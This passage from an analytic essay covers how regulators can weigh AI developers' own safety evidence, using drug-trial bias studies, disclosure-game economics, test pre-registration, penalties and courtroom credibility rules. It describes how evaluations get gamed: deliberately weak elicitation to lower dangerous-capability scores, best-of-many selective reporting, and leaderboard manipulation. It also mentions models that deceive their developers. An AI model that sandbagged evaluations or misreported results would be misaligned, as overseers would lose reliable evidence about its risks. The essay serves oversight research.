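The problem has continued. In 2025 *Brexanolone, zuranolone and related neurosteroid GABAA receptor positive allosteric modulators for postnatal depression* rated all six of its trials "unclear" for other bias because drug companies had sponsored them. The reviewers had a much more specific concern about one trial, because some results they had copied from a public registry later disappeared from it with no record of a change. The company said it had made the change for clarity, because it had not analysed any patients in those groups at that point. That may well be right, but the identical ratings did not distinguish this trial from the other five.

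Lundh and Hróbjartsson have since led work on a compromise, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT), which separates a reason for concern from a finding of bias. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* how 20 experts developed it with help from four supporting studies. A reviewer answers questions about a trial's funders and main academic researchers, judges whether there is "notable concern" about the trial as a whole, and records whether there was enough information to judge. Cochrane offers reviewers an unpublished version on its *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page, with a paper planned for submission in early 2026.

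Under TACIT, the reviewer can analyse the trials that raise concern separately, or repeat the analysis without them, instead of applying a discount to them. If the answer changes, the reviewer has measured the effect of conflicts of interest on that question rather than using an average from elsewhere.

An AI regulator could easily copy the questions, but the comparison needs independent results. If a developer has run nearly all the tests itself, setting aside its evidence would leave almost nothing to compare it with, which is the situation Bero warned about.

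### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

The closest equivalent for AI is a pair of results for the same model, one from the developer and one from an outside evaluator. A few such pairs exist for capability tests.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different set of problems. The higher figure could therefore be accurate and still mislead customers, who could not buy the version that achieved it.

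A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. Both figures came from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, so the gap does not measure a developer's dishonesty. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one for comparing models. The higher figure may be more useful to a regulator worried about what someone could do with the model, because a determined user would also build good software around it.

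Outside evaluators' figures vary as well. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published three different time horizons for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautioned that they were not robust. OpenAI's interest in the result cannot explain these differences, because the same outside evaluator made all three estimates. Method also explains some of any gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's, and a regulator would need many pairs of figures to tell how much.

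The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model and got different scores, so a company could gain by entering several versions even if none was better. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised. Still, the gap between versions of one Llama 4 model, Maverick, was unusually large. A specially tuned version ranked second when Meta announced it, while the version that people could download ranked 32nd when it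 was added to the site.

All these pairs concern model capability, and most became well known because the gap was large. Cases where an outsider confirms a developer's score rarely make the news. These pairs therefore show that large gaps occur, but not how often they occur or how large the typical gap is.

Paired results from developers and outsiders are scarcer for safety claims. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for safety problems and published the results. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not show how a developer's result differs from an outsider's on the same test, and each tester was judging a competitor. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, but the gaps it found went in both directions. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up was more reassuring than METR's, while Anthropic's flawed experiment on Opus 4.6 was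 more alarming than it should have been. Two cases, both from one company that invited scrutiny, can't establish the size of developers' bias or whether it has a consistent direction.

### When a developer wants a low score

The direction of the bias probably depends on what a test is for. A developer selling a model to programmers gains from a high score in coding. On a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the same developer gains from a low score, because a high one could mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. Developers can get low scores without falsifying anything, by giving the model poor instructions, denying it useful tools or stopping the test early. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation, and it takes less effort to do badly than to do well.

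Developers' errors would tend to raise scores on marketing benchmarks and lower them on tests of dangerous abilities, so a discount that a regulator calibrated on the first would not work for the second. Cybersecurity tests are even harder to correct, because the regulator may not know which result the developer wanted. A high score attracts customers who want to defend their systems, but it can also bring restrictions on who may use the model.

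Drug research contains a reversal of this type. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) collected 63 animal studies, mostly on rabbits and mice, of statins, which lower cholesterol. They could combine the results of 49. Statins reduced artery disease by an average of 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry funding, but by only 0.73 in studies with it. The gap remained when the researchers compared only blinded studies, or only those that accounted for all their animals.

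The researchers suggest that companies may benefit from modest estimates in animal studies. A company that drops a weak drug after animal tests saves the cost of human trials, whereas in human trials it wants a result that will win approval. This is a guess about motives that the study did not test. Industry was the sole funder of only three of the 63 studies, and unpublished studies could have distorted the results for both groups. But a regulator who had discounted the industry animal studies because of bias found in human trials would have reduced estimates that were already lower, and so increased the error.

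The same studies also show that a document's results and conclusions can be biased in opposite directions. The industry-funded studies found smaller effects, yet 18 of 19 concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry funding. Cochrane found a similar mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored human trials. For system cards, this suggests treating a developer's data and its interpretation of that data as separate evidence. An assessor might accept the scores on a manipulation test but give little weight to the developer's explanation of why they are not worrying.

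A regulator could keep a fixed discount but set its direction in advance for each type of claim. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities would count for less, and so would high scores on tests of safeguards. This would deal with the clearest cases but would not settle how large the discount should be. For selective reporting, the right size depends on information that the developer has and the regulator usually doesn't.

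### How many attempts lie behind one pass

In the running example, 10% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones pass a single honest test. Now suppose the developer runs the test several times and reports only the best result. An unsafe model fails each attempt with a probability of 90%, so if the attempts are independent:

chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass = 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>

where n is the number of attempts. For safe models the formula is 1 − 0.05<sup>n</sup>, which is almost 100% after two attempts. The chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe is 6.3% after three attempts, as in the earlier example of selective reporting, and 14% after ten.

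The fourth column of the table gives the value of k that would correct for each number of attempts. The last column covers a case where the attempts are not fully independent.

| Attempts | Unsafe model gets a pass | Chance the model is unsafe | Right value of k | Chance the model is unsafe if attempts are partly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.6% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 4.5% | 0.74 | 3.6% |
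| 3 | 27.1% | 6.3% | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 0.47 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 14.0% | 0.19 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 18.0% | 0.06 | 11.1% |

With k at ½, the regulator estimates a 7.5% chance that the model is unsafe. That is about right if the developer made four attempts, but it is almost three times the correct figure if the developer made one and about half the correct figure if it made ten. Under a 5% limit, the regulator should approve the model if the developer made two attempts but not if it made three.

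Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that failed because it lacks some safeguard will probably fail again if the developer repeats the same questions. If every attempt gives the same result as the first, ten attempts help the developer no more than one, and the chance that the model is unsafe stays at 2.6%. The last column assumes that half of all models, safe or unsafe, repeat their first result every time, while the attempts of the other half are independent. Ten attempts then leave an 8.8% chance that the model is unsafe, and the discount is about right for seven attempts instead of four.

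So the right discount depends on how correlated the attempts are as well as how many there were, and the developer influences both. It can reduce the correlation by rewording the questions, changing the instructions or entering a slightly different version of the model. Twenty-seven independent attempts, as many as the versions Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, would leave a 19.1% chance that the model is unsafe, barely below the 20% the regulator started with. Meta's versions were presumably similar, which would have weakened the effect of selection, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

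A pass is also harder to interpret if the developer changed the model between attempts. The developer may have found a fault, fixed it and tested again, as a regulator would want, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed that particular test, possibly fixing nothing else. Either way, it could report a pass on the tenth attempt, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases because it rests on the assumption that the model stays the same.

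For tests of dangerous abilities, many attempts can be a good sign. A developer that tries ten ways of getting a model to explain how to make a weapon and reports the highest score has searched harder for the danger than one that tried once. If it reports the lowest score, it understates the ability it found. The regulator therefore needs to know how many results there were and which one the developer chose to report.

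A regulator that knew how many times a developer had attempted the test, and roughly how the attempts were related, could calculate a correction for each report. A regulator that knew neither would have to guess how both vary across developers. If one, four and ten independent attempts were equally common, the chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe would be about 8.5%. The regulator could use that figure as a default and replace it with 2.6% for any developer that proved it had made only one attempt. The proof would have to be complete records of test runs or a register that developers filled in before testing, because a developer that hides nine failures can also claim to have run the test once.

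## How developers change their evidence in response to the rule

A regulator's rule for weighing evidence changes the evidence developers supply, because they consider the rule when deciding what to test, what to publish and how strongly to word it. For example, a developer that failed a test nine times and then passed will hide the failures only if it benefits from hiding them, which depends partly on the rule. Economists have studied these choices for decades, mostly with simple models in which each side anticipates the other.

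### When silence gives a developer away

In a disclosure game, a party with a stake in a decision may withhold evidence but can't falsify it. For example, scores on a safety test might be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The regulator uses a developer's actual score if the developer publishes it, and otherwise assumes the average score of all the developers that didn't publish.

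If everyone stayed silent, the regulator would credit each developer with 50, so those scoring above 50 would do better to publish. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on down to zero. A regulator can skip these steps by treating silence as the worst possible score. Every developer above zero then publishes, and the regulator learns all the scores without needing to apply a discount.

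Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision-maker may be able to rely on a single interested party if the decision-maker reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the party wants. AI regulators will often lack this knowledge. They can't be suspicious about a missing result from a test they have never heard of. On a cybersecurity test, they may not know which result the developer would want to hide.

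Silence also becomes harder to read if the developer might have nothing to publish. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has no result, and it can't prove this. Developers with low scores can now pass for developers without one. The cut-off t, below which they stay silent, is the score that equals the average among all silent developers:

t = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (t/100)]

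The 20% of developers without a result would have averaged 50, while those hiding a score below the cutoff t average t/2. Solving for t gives about 31. The regulator therefore credits every silent developer with about 31 points, which is too little on average for those with no result and too much for most of those hiding one.

| Chance that a developer has no result | Developers hide scores below | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
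|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 18 | 78% |
| 20% | 31 | 55% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |

A regulator can move up this table by making the test compulsory. Once every developer must have a result, silence has no innocent explanation. (Courts can reach a similar point by inferring that evidence a party withheld was unfavourable.)

### Readers who are too trusting

People are often less suspicious of silence than they are in the model. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld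 more.

AI assessors usually don't find out what a silent developer was hiding, so nothing prompts them to correct their first impression. If a regulator keeps giving 50 points to developers that don't disclose their scores, every developer with a score below 50 can gain an average of 25 points by hiding it.

A poorly designed discount can lead developers to withhold more results. Suppose the regulator halves every published score but still gives silent developers the true average of their group. With a 20% chance of no result, the cut-off for publishing rises from 31 to 100. Nobody publishes, because even a perfect score would count as 50, the same as publishing nothing. The discount formula described earlier avoids this because it moves the regulator's estimate back towards its starting point instead of towards zero. A similar discount applied only to favourable scores would count an 80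 as 65, and any score above 31 would still be worth publishing.

### Rivals and critics as a second source

A regulator that can't tell what a developer's omissions imply may be able to rely on a competitor or a campaign group to supply the missing evidence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated decision-maker if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Otherwise, competition generally isn't enough for a decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed. For example, two AI companies may both want regulators to believe that a certain type of model is safe, so neither would gain by publishing evidence that it isn't.

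Adding sources can even leave the regulator knowing less, because evidence costs money to produce. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who decide how much to spend on finding evidence and then whether to reveal it. The decision-maker's estimate is low when an expert reports nothing, so the expert gains by finding a favourable result and publishing it. If other experts are also reporting, their evidence will on average correct part of that low estimate anyway, so each expert gains less from its own research and does less of it, even if the experts are on opposite sides. The decision-maker may therefore prefer one well-informed partisan to several poorly informed ones. The result assumes that each expert's payoff rises in proportion to the decision-maker's estimate, which fits a company's share price better than a yes-or-no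 decision on release.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, extra sources of evidence encourage each party to reveal more when hiding or faking evidence costs money. If revealing evidence costs money instead, extra sources encourage each party to reveal less, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. Outside testing adds a source of evidence, so it is likely to work better alongside penalties for concealment than as a replacement for them.

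### What exaggeration costs

Developers can also stretch the evidence they publish. They might describe a borderline result as clear or leave out a failed condition. Let each credited point be worth b to the developer, and let exaggerating by i points cost c × i²/2. The cost could include legal risk, lost reputation and the staff time needed to make the claim hold up. It rises faster than the exaggeration itself, because a slightly generous wording is easy to defend and a large falsehood is not. The developer chooses i to make its net gain as large as possible:

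net gain = b × i − c × i²/2

Each further point of exaggeration earns the developer b and costs it c × i, so the developer stops at i = b/c, where the two are equal. If b is $2 million and c is $0.2 million, the developer exaggerates by 10 points.

A regulator that knows developers inflate their scores by 10 points subtracts 10 points and reaches the correct score. The developer still spends $10 million on the exaggeration, because an honest company would lose the same 10 points and look worse than it is. A fixed deduction therefore gives honest developers a reason to exaggerate.

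The right deduction also differs between companies. If a developer with little reputation to lose has a c of only $0.1 million, it exaggerates by 20 points, while one with a c of $0.4 million exaggerates by 5. Deducting 10 points from both would leave the first overrated by 10 points and the second underrated by 5.

A regulator could instead credit only a fraction of each reported point. This reduces exaggeration but also the reward for making the model safer. In the table, the developer can also raise its true score, at a cost of $0.1 million × (points gained)²/2.

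| Rule | Exaggeration | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 10 points | 20 points |
| Full credit, minus a flat 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Half credit for each point | 5 points | 10 points |
| Full credit, with exaggeration twice as costly | 5 points | 20 points |

Half credit halves both columns, so exaggeration makes up the same proportion of the developer's report as before. Only the approach in the last row removes exaggeration without also removing safety work. This is a strong argument for spending money on checks and penalties before increasing a discount, though the table assumes that a regulator can deter exaggeration without also deterring honest reporting.

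Regulators may have to accept some exaggeration even under a well-designed test. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet studied tests whose inputs a company can secretly falsify at a cost. When quality could take many levels, the best test for the decision-maker still allowed some falsification, possibly at great expense to the company. A test immune to falsification would leave the company better off, but it too was inefficient.

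### Making a bluff unprofitable

A rule also affects which products developers submit in the first place. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considered a company that knows its product is bad but might get it approved through a lucky result. If the test costs C, approval is worth R, and a bad product wins approval with probability a, the company expects to make a × R − C. It will therefore stay away if:

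a < C ÷ R

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a $10 million drug trial that results in approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the ratio of cost to reward (C/R) is 10%. A company would lose $5 million on average by testing an ineffective drug, so only companies with effective drugs run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, C/R falls to 1% and a company can expect to gain $40 million by testing an ineffective drug. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, about 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial had not changed. Cutting the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make testing them unprofitable again.

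The same researchers applied the rule to simplified versions of the American drug regulator's standards, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the average profit from submitting a drug the company knows is a placebo.

| Standard of evidence | Chance of approving a placebo | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
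| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last standard is looser than the agency's usual practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. For an average late-stage trial, Tetenov (2016) calculated in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that a false-approval rate of around 15% would deter bluffing. The usual standards are therefore stricter than needed to deter bluffing with an ordinary drug, but can be too lax for a blockbuster.

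A major AI model resembles the blockbuster, since testing it costs little compared with what its release could earn. Suppose the tests and an audit cost $5 million and release is worth $2 billion. To deter a bluff, the false-approval rate would have to be under 0.25%, but the test in the running example passes 10% of unsafe models. That test would work as a deterrent only if release were worth less than $50 million. The money spent on training the model doesn't deter a bluff, because it is gone whether or not the company applies for approval.

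A regulator could penalize failure more heavily instead of trying to find a nearly perfect test. If failing meant forfeiting a $220 million deposit, a developer that knew its model was unsafe would expect to lose about $3 million by applying. A developer with a safe model, which passes 95% of the time, would still expect to make almost $1.9 billion. A long ban on retesting could have a similar effect. Tetenov's earlier paper describes an extreme version, in which the regulator ignores the test result and approves anyone willing to spend as much as a worthless product would earn. This could work if good products earn more than bad ones, but it would be reckless for AI because an unsafe model can be just as profitable as a safe one.

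### What the threshold assumes

The deterrence argument depends on developers knowing that their product is bad. An AI company often won't know, and if it sincerely believes that an unsafe model is safe, it will expect to pass and will apply. Tetenov shows that the threshold can still work when applicants are uncertain, but not if the rewards for a very good product are disproportionately large. In his example, approval is worth nothing to the company if the product is harmful, 1 if it is useless and 10 if it is good. The test costs 0.5, and the company thinks there is a 90% chance that its product is harmful. It still applies, because the small chance of a large reward is worth 0.84 to it, and the regulator loses on average. AI developers hoping to lead the market face a similar gamble.

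*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their products may do. Charging them for damage afterwards is then not enough, because they expect to owe little. The paper recommends that the regulator either approve a model or require a limited trial, set the trial's size, and use the results to decide on full release. This approach doesn't rely on developers' own fears to prevent the release of unsafe models.

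The regulator must also know the company's costs (C) and expected profits (R). A company has reason to overstate its costs and understate its expected profits, since both make a lenient threshold look sufficient. It can also choose a cheaper test, and Bates and colleagues point out that a bluffer would prefer small trials, which cost less and give more erratic results. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models applicants who choose the size of their trial by weighing its benefit against the cost of each additional observation. An AI regulator would probably have to set a minimum number of test questions and attempts.

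The threshold is also derived for a regulator that fears an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a better opinion of applicants should accept weaker evidence. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, so a flood of deliberate bluffs seems less likely than in Tetenov's model. But each developer can produce many versions of a model and needs only one to pass.

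The simple form of the rule fails when a developer can make several attempts, because each one raises the chance of a lucky pass. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to companies that collect evidence in stages and stop whenever they choose. The regulator keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow if the product is bad. A likelihood ratio has this property. In the running example, a pass multiplies the score by 9.5 and a failure multiplies it by about 0.056. An unsafe model passes 10% of the time, so its average multiplier is exactly 1.

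The chance that a bad product's score ever reaches a given level is at most 1 divided by that level. The regulator can therefore release rewards in steps. If entering costs $10 million, it might allow limited sales worth $40 million when the score reaches 10, and wider sales worth another $600 million when it reaches 100. A company with a bad product can then expect at most $4 million from the first step and $6 million from the second, whenever it chooses to stop, so on average it earns no more than its entry cost. These limits no longer hold if the company can leave its failures out of the score.

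### Registering tests in advance

Regulators can make it harder for developers to leave out failures by requiring them to declare each test before running it. The EU adopted this requirement for food safety in 2019, after the dispute over glyphosate led more than a million people to sign a petition calling partly for changes in how the EU assesses pesticides. Under Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied to new applications since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application must notify the European Food Safety Authority of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify the agency, so a company can't hide a study done there unless the laboratory breaks the law too.

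Under the law, if a company leaves out a study it had notified to EFSA, or submits one it hadn't, and can't justify this, its application is invalid. It can supply the missing study or notification and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking the new application. For an AI developer, that wait could be longer than a model's commercial life.

When tests are registered, a missing result is evidence. In the disclosure game, a developer with a low score could pass for one with no result, but it can't do so if the register lists a test whose result was never published. Registration also provides the number of attempts, which the earlier calculation of repeated testing needed. If a developer reports one pass and the register also shows an independent failure, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 32%, not 2.6%.

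Without a register, a regulator can try to compensate for hidden attempts by making each one harder to pass. To keep an unsafe model's chance of passing at least one of three attempts at 10%, the regulator must limit its chance of passing each attempt to about 3.5%. But a harder test gives the developer a reason to try more often. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, by Michaillat and McCloskey, addresses the same problem in academic research by setting stricter thresholds that account for how researchers will respond. This method requires a good estimate of the cost of each additional attempt, which may be close to zero for an automated AI test.

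Evidence from medicine suggests that registering a trial's main outcome in advance can change results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by an American public institute before and after 2000, when researchers began to do this. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of 30 trials before 2000, but in only 2 of 25 afterwards. Better ordinary treatment may explain some of the change, since it leaves a new drug less room to help. Companies might also respond differently from publicly funded researchers.

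A register needs enforcement to work well. American law requires the results of many clinical trials to appear on a public register within a year of completion. When Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,200 trials in 2020, only 41% had met the deadline and 64% had reported results, whether on time or late. The regulator had not yet fined anyone.

AI developers run automated tests constantly during training and can't usefully register every one. A practical rule might require them to register only the tests they will cite to justify a release, and to declare the pass mark and the number of attempts beforehand. But a developer could still rehearse in private and register a test only once it was confident of passing. An auditor with access to records of computer use could look for such rehearsals, and testing with questions the developer has never seen would make rehearsing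 less useful.

If developers must report every result and failures count against them, their safest course is to skip any test that isn't required. Regulators therefore need to require testing as well as reporting. They might also treat exploratory searches for dangers more leniently than tests meant to show that a model is safe, so that developers aren't penalized for searching thoroughly.

### Penalties for false statements

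Penalties raise c, the cost of exaggeration. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

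For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million under the European law and $1 million under the Californian one. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, its expected fine would be €60 million under the European law and $100,000 under the Californian one. An expected fine of $100,000 would hardly affect a decision about a release worth $2 billion, although a lawsuit by the state's attorney general could damage the company's reputation far more than the fine would.

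A cap on fines also means that once a developer has said something likely to attract the maximum fine, exaggerating further adds little to its legal risk. In the model, total exaggeration stays limited because each extra point costs more than the last.

The two laws treat omissions differently. The European law covers incomplete answers, so an official who asks for every test a developer ran on a dangerous ability can penalise the company for leaving some out, but the official has to know what to ask for. The Californian law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but beyond such duties it mainly penalises companies for what they say. A cautious lawyer might therefore make public documents shorter and vaguer, which would reduce both false claims and useful information. Neither law's penalties would do much about a generous but defensible interpretation,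 like Anthropic's reading of its influence-campaign test.

### Late disclosure

A developer can also disclose everything, but late. OpenAI was slow to give notice of a 2026 breach that affected a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. A company may need time to work out what happened, so lateness doesn't prove that it was hiding something. But until it gives notice, anyone relying on its silence will act as though there had been no breach.

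If a developer has a record of reporting incidents late, an assessor should be less reassured by a month without a report. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious incident in any month. If the developer reports 90% of incidents within the month, there is about a 0.5% chance that one occurred in a month without a report. If it reports only 30% in time, the chance is about 3.6%, about seven times as high. An assessor can estimate these rates by comparing the dates on which a company discovered and reported past incidents, provided that someone can check the discovery dates in the company's records.

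Legal deadlines have the same weakness, because they usually run from when the company discovers the problem. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that is slow to investigate its own logs therefore gets a later deadline. The law also defines incidents narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely, so a break-in at a website could fall outside it. For incidents like that, a regulator may have to require notice of any unauthorised access to outside systems, and set the deadline from the time the company's logs first recorded it.

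## Which courtroom rules about credibility carry over to regulators and auditors

An AI regulator could borrow the courts' long-standing rules for late, missing and self-serving evidence, but it should first check whether the reason for each rule holds in a safety review. A rule's age alone is a poor reason to adopt it. FindLaw's *Admitting Error and Admitting Fingerprints* points out that nobody has rigorously tested most courtroom rules of evidence. Its example is the rule that lets jurors hear what a dying person said about the cause of death, on the theory that no one would lie about their killer just before meeting God.

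### What American jurors hear about witnesses

The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses* is a model instruction for civil trials in the federal courts of the western United States. Under it, jurors may consider how well a witness could see, hear or know the things described, and how well the witness remembers them. They may also consider the witness's manner, any bias or interest in the outcome, whether other evidence contradicted the testimony, how reasonable the testimony is in light of all the evidence, and anything else that bears on believability. They may believe all, part or none of what a witness says.

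The instruction assigns no weights to these factors. Interest is one of several, which is consistent with the rulings against discounting testimony automatically. An AI developer's interest makes its evidence less credible, but its knowledge makes that evidence more credible, since the company with the most to gain from a test also knows the most about what happened in it.

A trial witness is one person describing what he or she knows. A system card combines the work of dozens of people and rarely names who is responsible for a particular claim. An assessor who wants to judge how someone knows a claim is true must first find out who ran the test and then talk to that person, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

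### How a safety review differs from a trial

A court can't go out and find its own facts. Allen and Nafisi, in *Daubert and Its Discontents*, describe the legal system as having no independent body of knowledge. It depends on witnesses and exhibits from parties who may or may not gain from the truth. American courts therefore have disinterested jurors or judges decide the facts, and they add protections. An opposing lawyer questions each witness and offers rival evidence, and the judge excludes some evidence that jurors might overrate. The jury then gives one verdict on what it has heard, and later evidence seldom reopens the case.

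When a developer submits a safety report to an AI regulator, there is usually no opposing party to challenge it, and rivals or campaigners who want to do so can't demand the company's documents as a litigant could. Rules that exclude evidence are also less useful, because the official who decides to exclude an item has already read it.

But regulators, unlike jurors, may be able to inspect records, order another test and change their minds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. By 1 September, the company had run more tests and concluded that the model had reached that level. Jurors deciding in August would have had to reach a verdict without those later tests.

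A juror who doubts a witness can only give the testimony less weight, but a regulator can often check whether a claim it doubts is true. Some rules that help jurors weigh evidence are therefore more useful to a regulator for deciding what to check next.

### Corroboration

Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, the weight of the evidence does not necessarily depend on the number of witnesses. A second witness adds the most when they are unlikely to share the first witness's mistake or motive.

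*Berner v. Ferris* (Robinson, 1976), a Texas appeal decision, concerned a married couple who sued a driver for hitting their car from behind. Mr Berner testified that pain in his neck and shoulders had cost him 29 weeks of work, and Mrs Berner supported his account. Nobody contradicted them, yet the jury awarded nothing for his pain or lost earnings, and the court let the verdict stand. Mrs Berner was also suing, so she had much the same stake in the case as her husband.

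A second team at the same AI company corroborates the first in a similarly limited way. It may catch a slip in the calculations, but it shares the employer's interest and often uses the same methods. Better corroboration sometimes comes from outside the company. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during one of the company's own tests, and that OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could confirm that the flaws were real and new, and they don't earn money from Astra. They could not confirm how little human help Astra had needed, which a regulator would have to establish from OpenAI's logs.

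The preference for corroboration carries over mostly unchanged. A regulator can improve on the courtroom rule because it can commission a second source instead of waiting for a party to supply one.

### Claims that nobody could contradict

In Texas, an interested witness's testimony normally goes to the jury even if nobody has contradicted it. The state's Supreme Court allows an exception, which Robinson quotes, for testimony that is clear, direct and positive, with nothing to discredit it. The case for the exception is stronger if the other side had the means to disprove the testimony and failed to, and weaker if nobody could readily have contradicted it even if it was untrue. Mr Berner's testimony about his pain was of this second kind, since only he could feel it.

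The logic applies equally outside a courtroom. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false, and nobody ever contradicts a true claim. The table shows what an assessor should conclude if nobody contradicts the claim.

| Chance that someone would expose the claim if it were false | Chance it is false, given that nobody has contradicted it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
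| 0% | 20% |

Texas judges have also worked out which claims belong near the bottom of such a table. According to a 1996 decision of the Texas Court of Civil Appeals, the rule targets evidence that is impossible to counter, not evidence that is merely difficult to counter. A 2009 ruling excerpted by Houston Opinions distinguishes facts that people can observe, which an opponent can dispute, from a person's intent or knowledge, which an opponent generally can't.

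The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals applied the rule in *Laughlin v. Bergman* (2000). Edward Bergman, a lawyer, knew that his client John Laughlin was about to lose his post at a company. When Laughlin asked what that day's meeting was about, Bergman said he did not know. He later swore that he had not intended to deceive Laughlin. The court refused to count that statement as support for ending the case without a trial, because it concerned Bergman's own state of mind.

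AI developers make many statements of this type. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at Astra's launch that the company would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a certain level" and would withhold scaling if necessary. No outsider can contradict a statement about what OpenAI intends to do. But if the company named the measure and the level at which it would stop, anyone with access to the measurements could tell whether it had kept its word. A regulator can use the Texas rule to get developers to rewrite vague assurances as claims that somebody could disprove.

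One part of the rule needs changing. Texas courts treat a claim as open to challenge even when challenging it is hard work, which makes sense because litigants can demand each other's documents. Critics of an AI company usually can't demand its documents. For example, what data went into a model is an observable fact, but people who have never seen the training records can't dispute a statement about it. The assessor should therefore ask whether anyone with the necessary access has tried to disprove the claim, and give no weight to the lack of challenge from everyone else.

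### No shortcuts on a party's own word

Roger Reeves supervised part of a factory until his employer fired him, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He argued that the real reason was his age. A jury agreed, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Reeves v. Sanderson* (2000).

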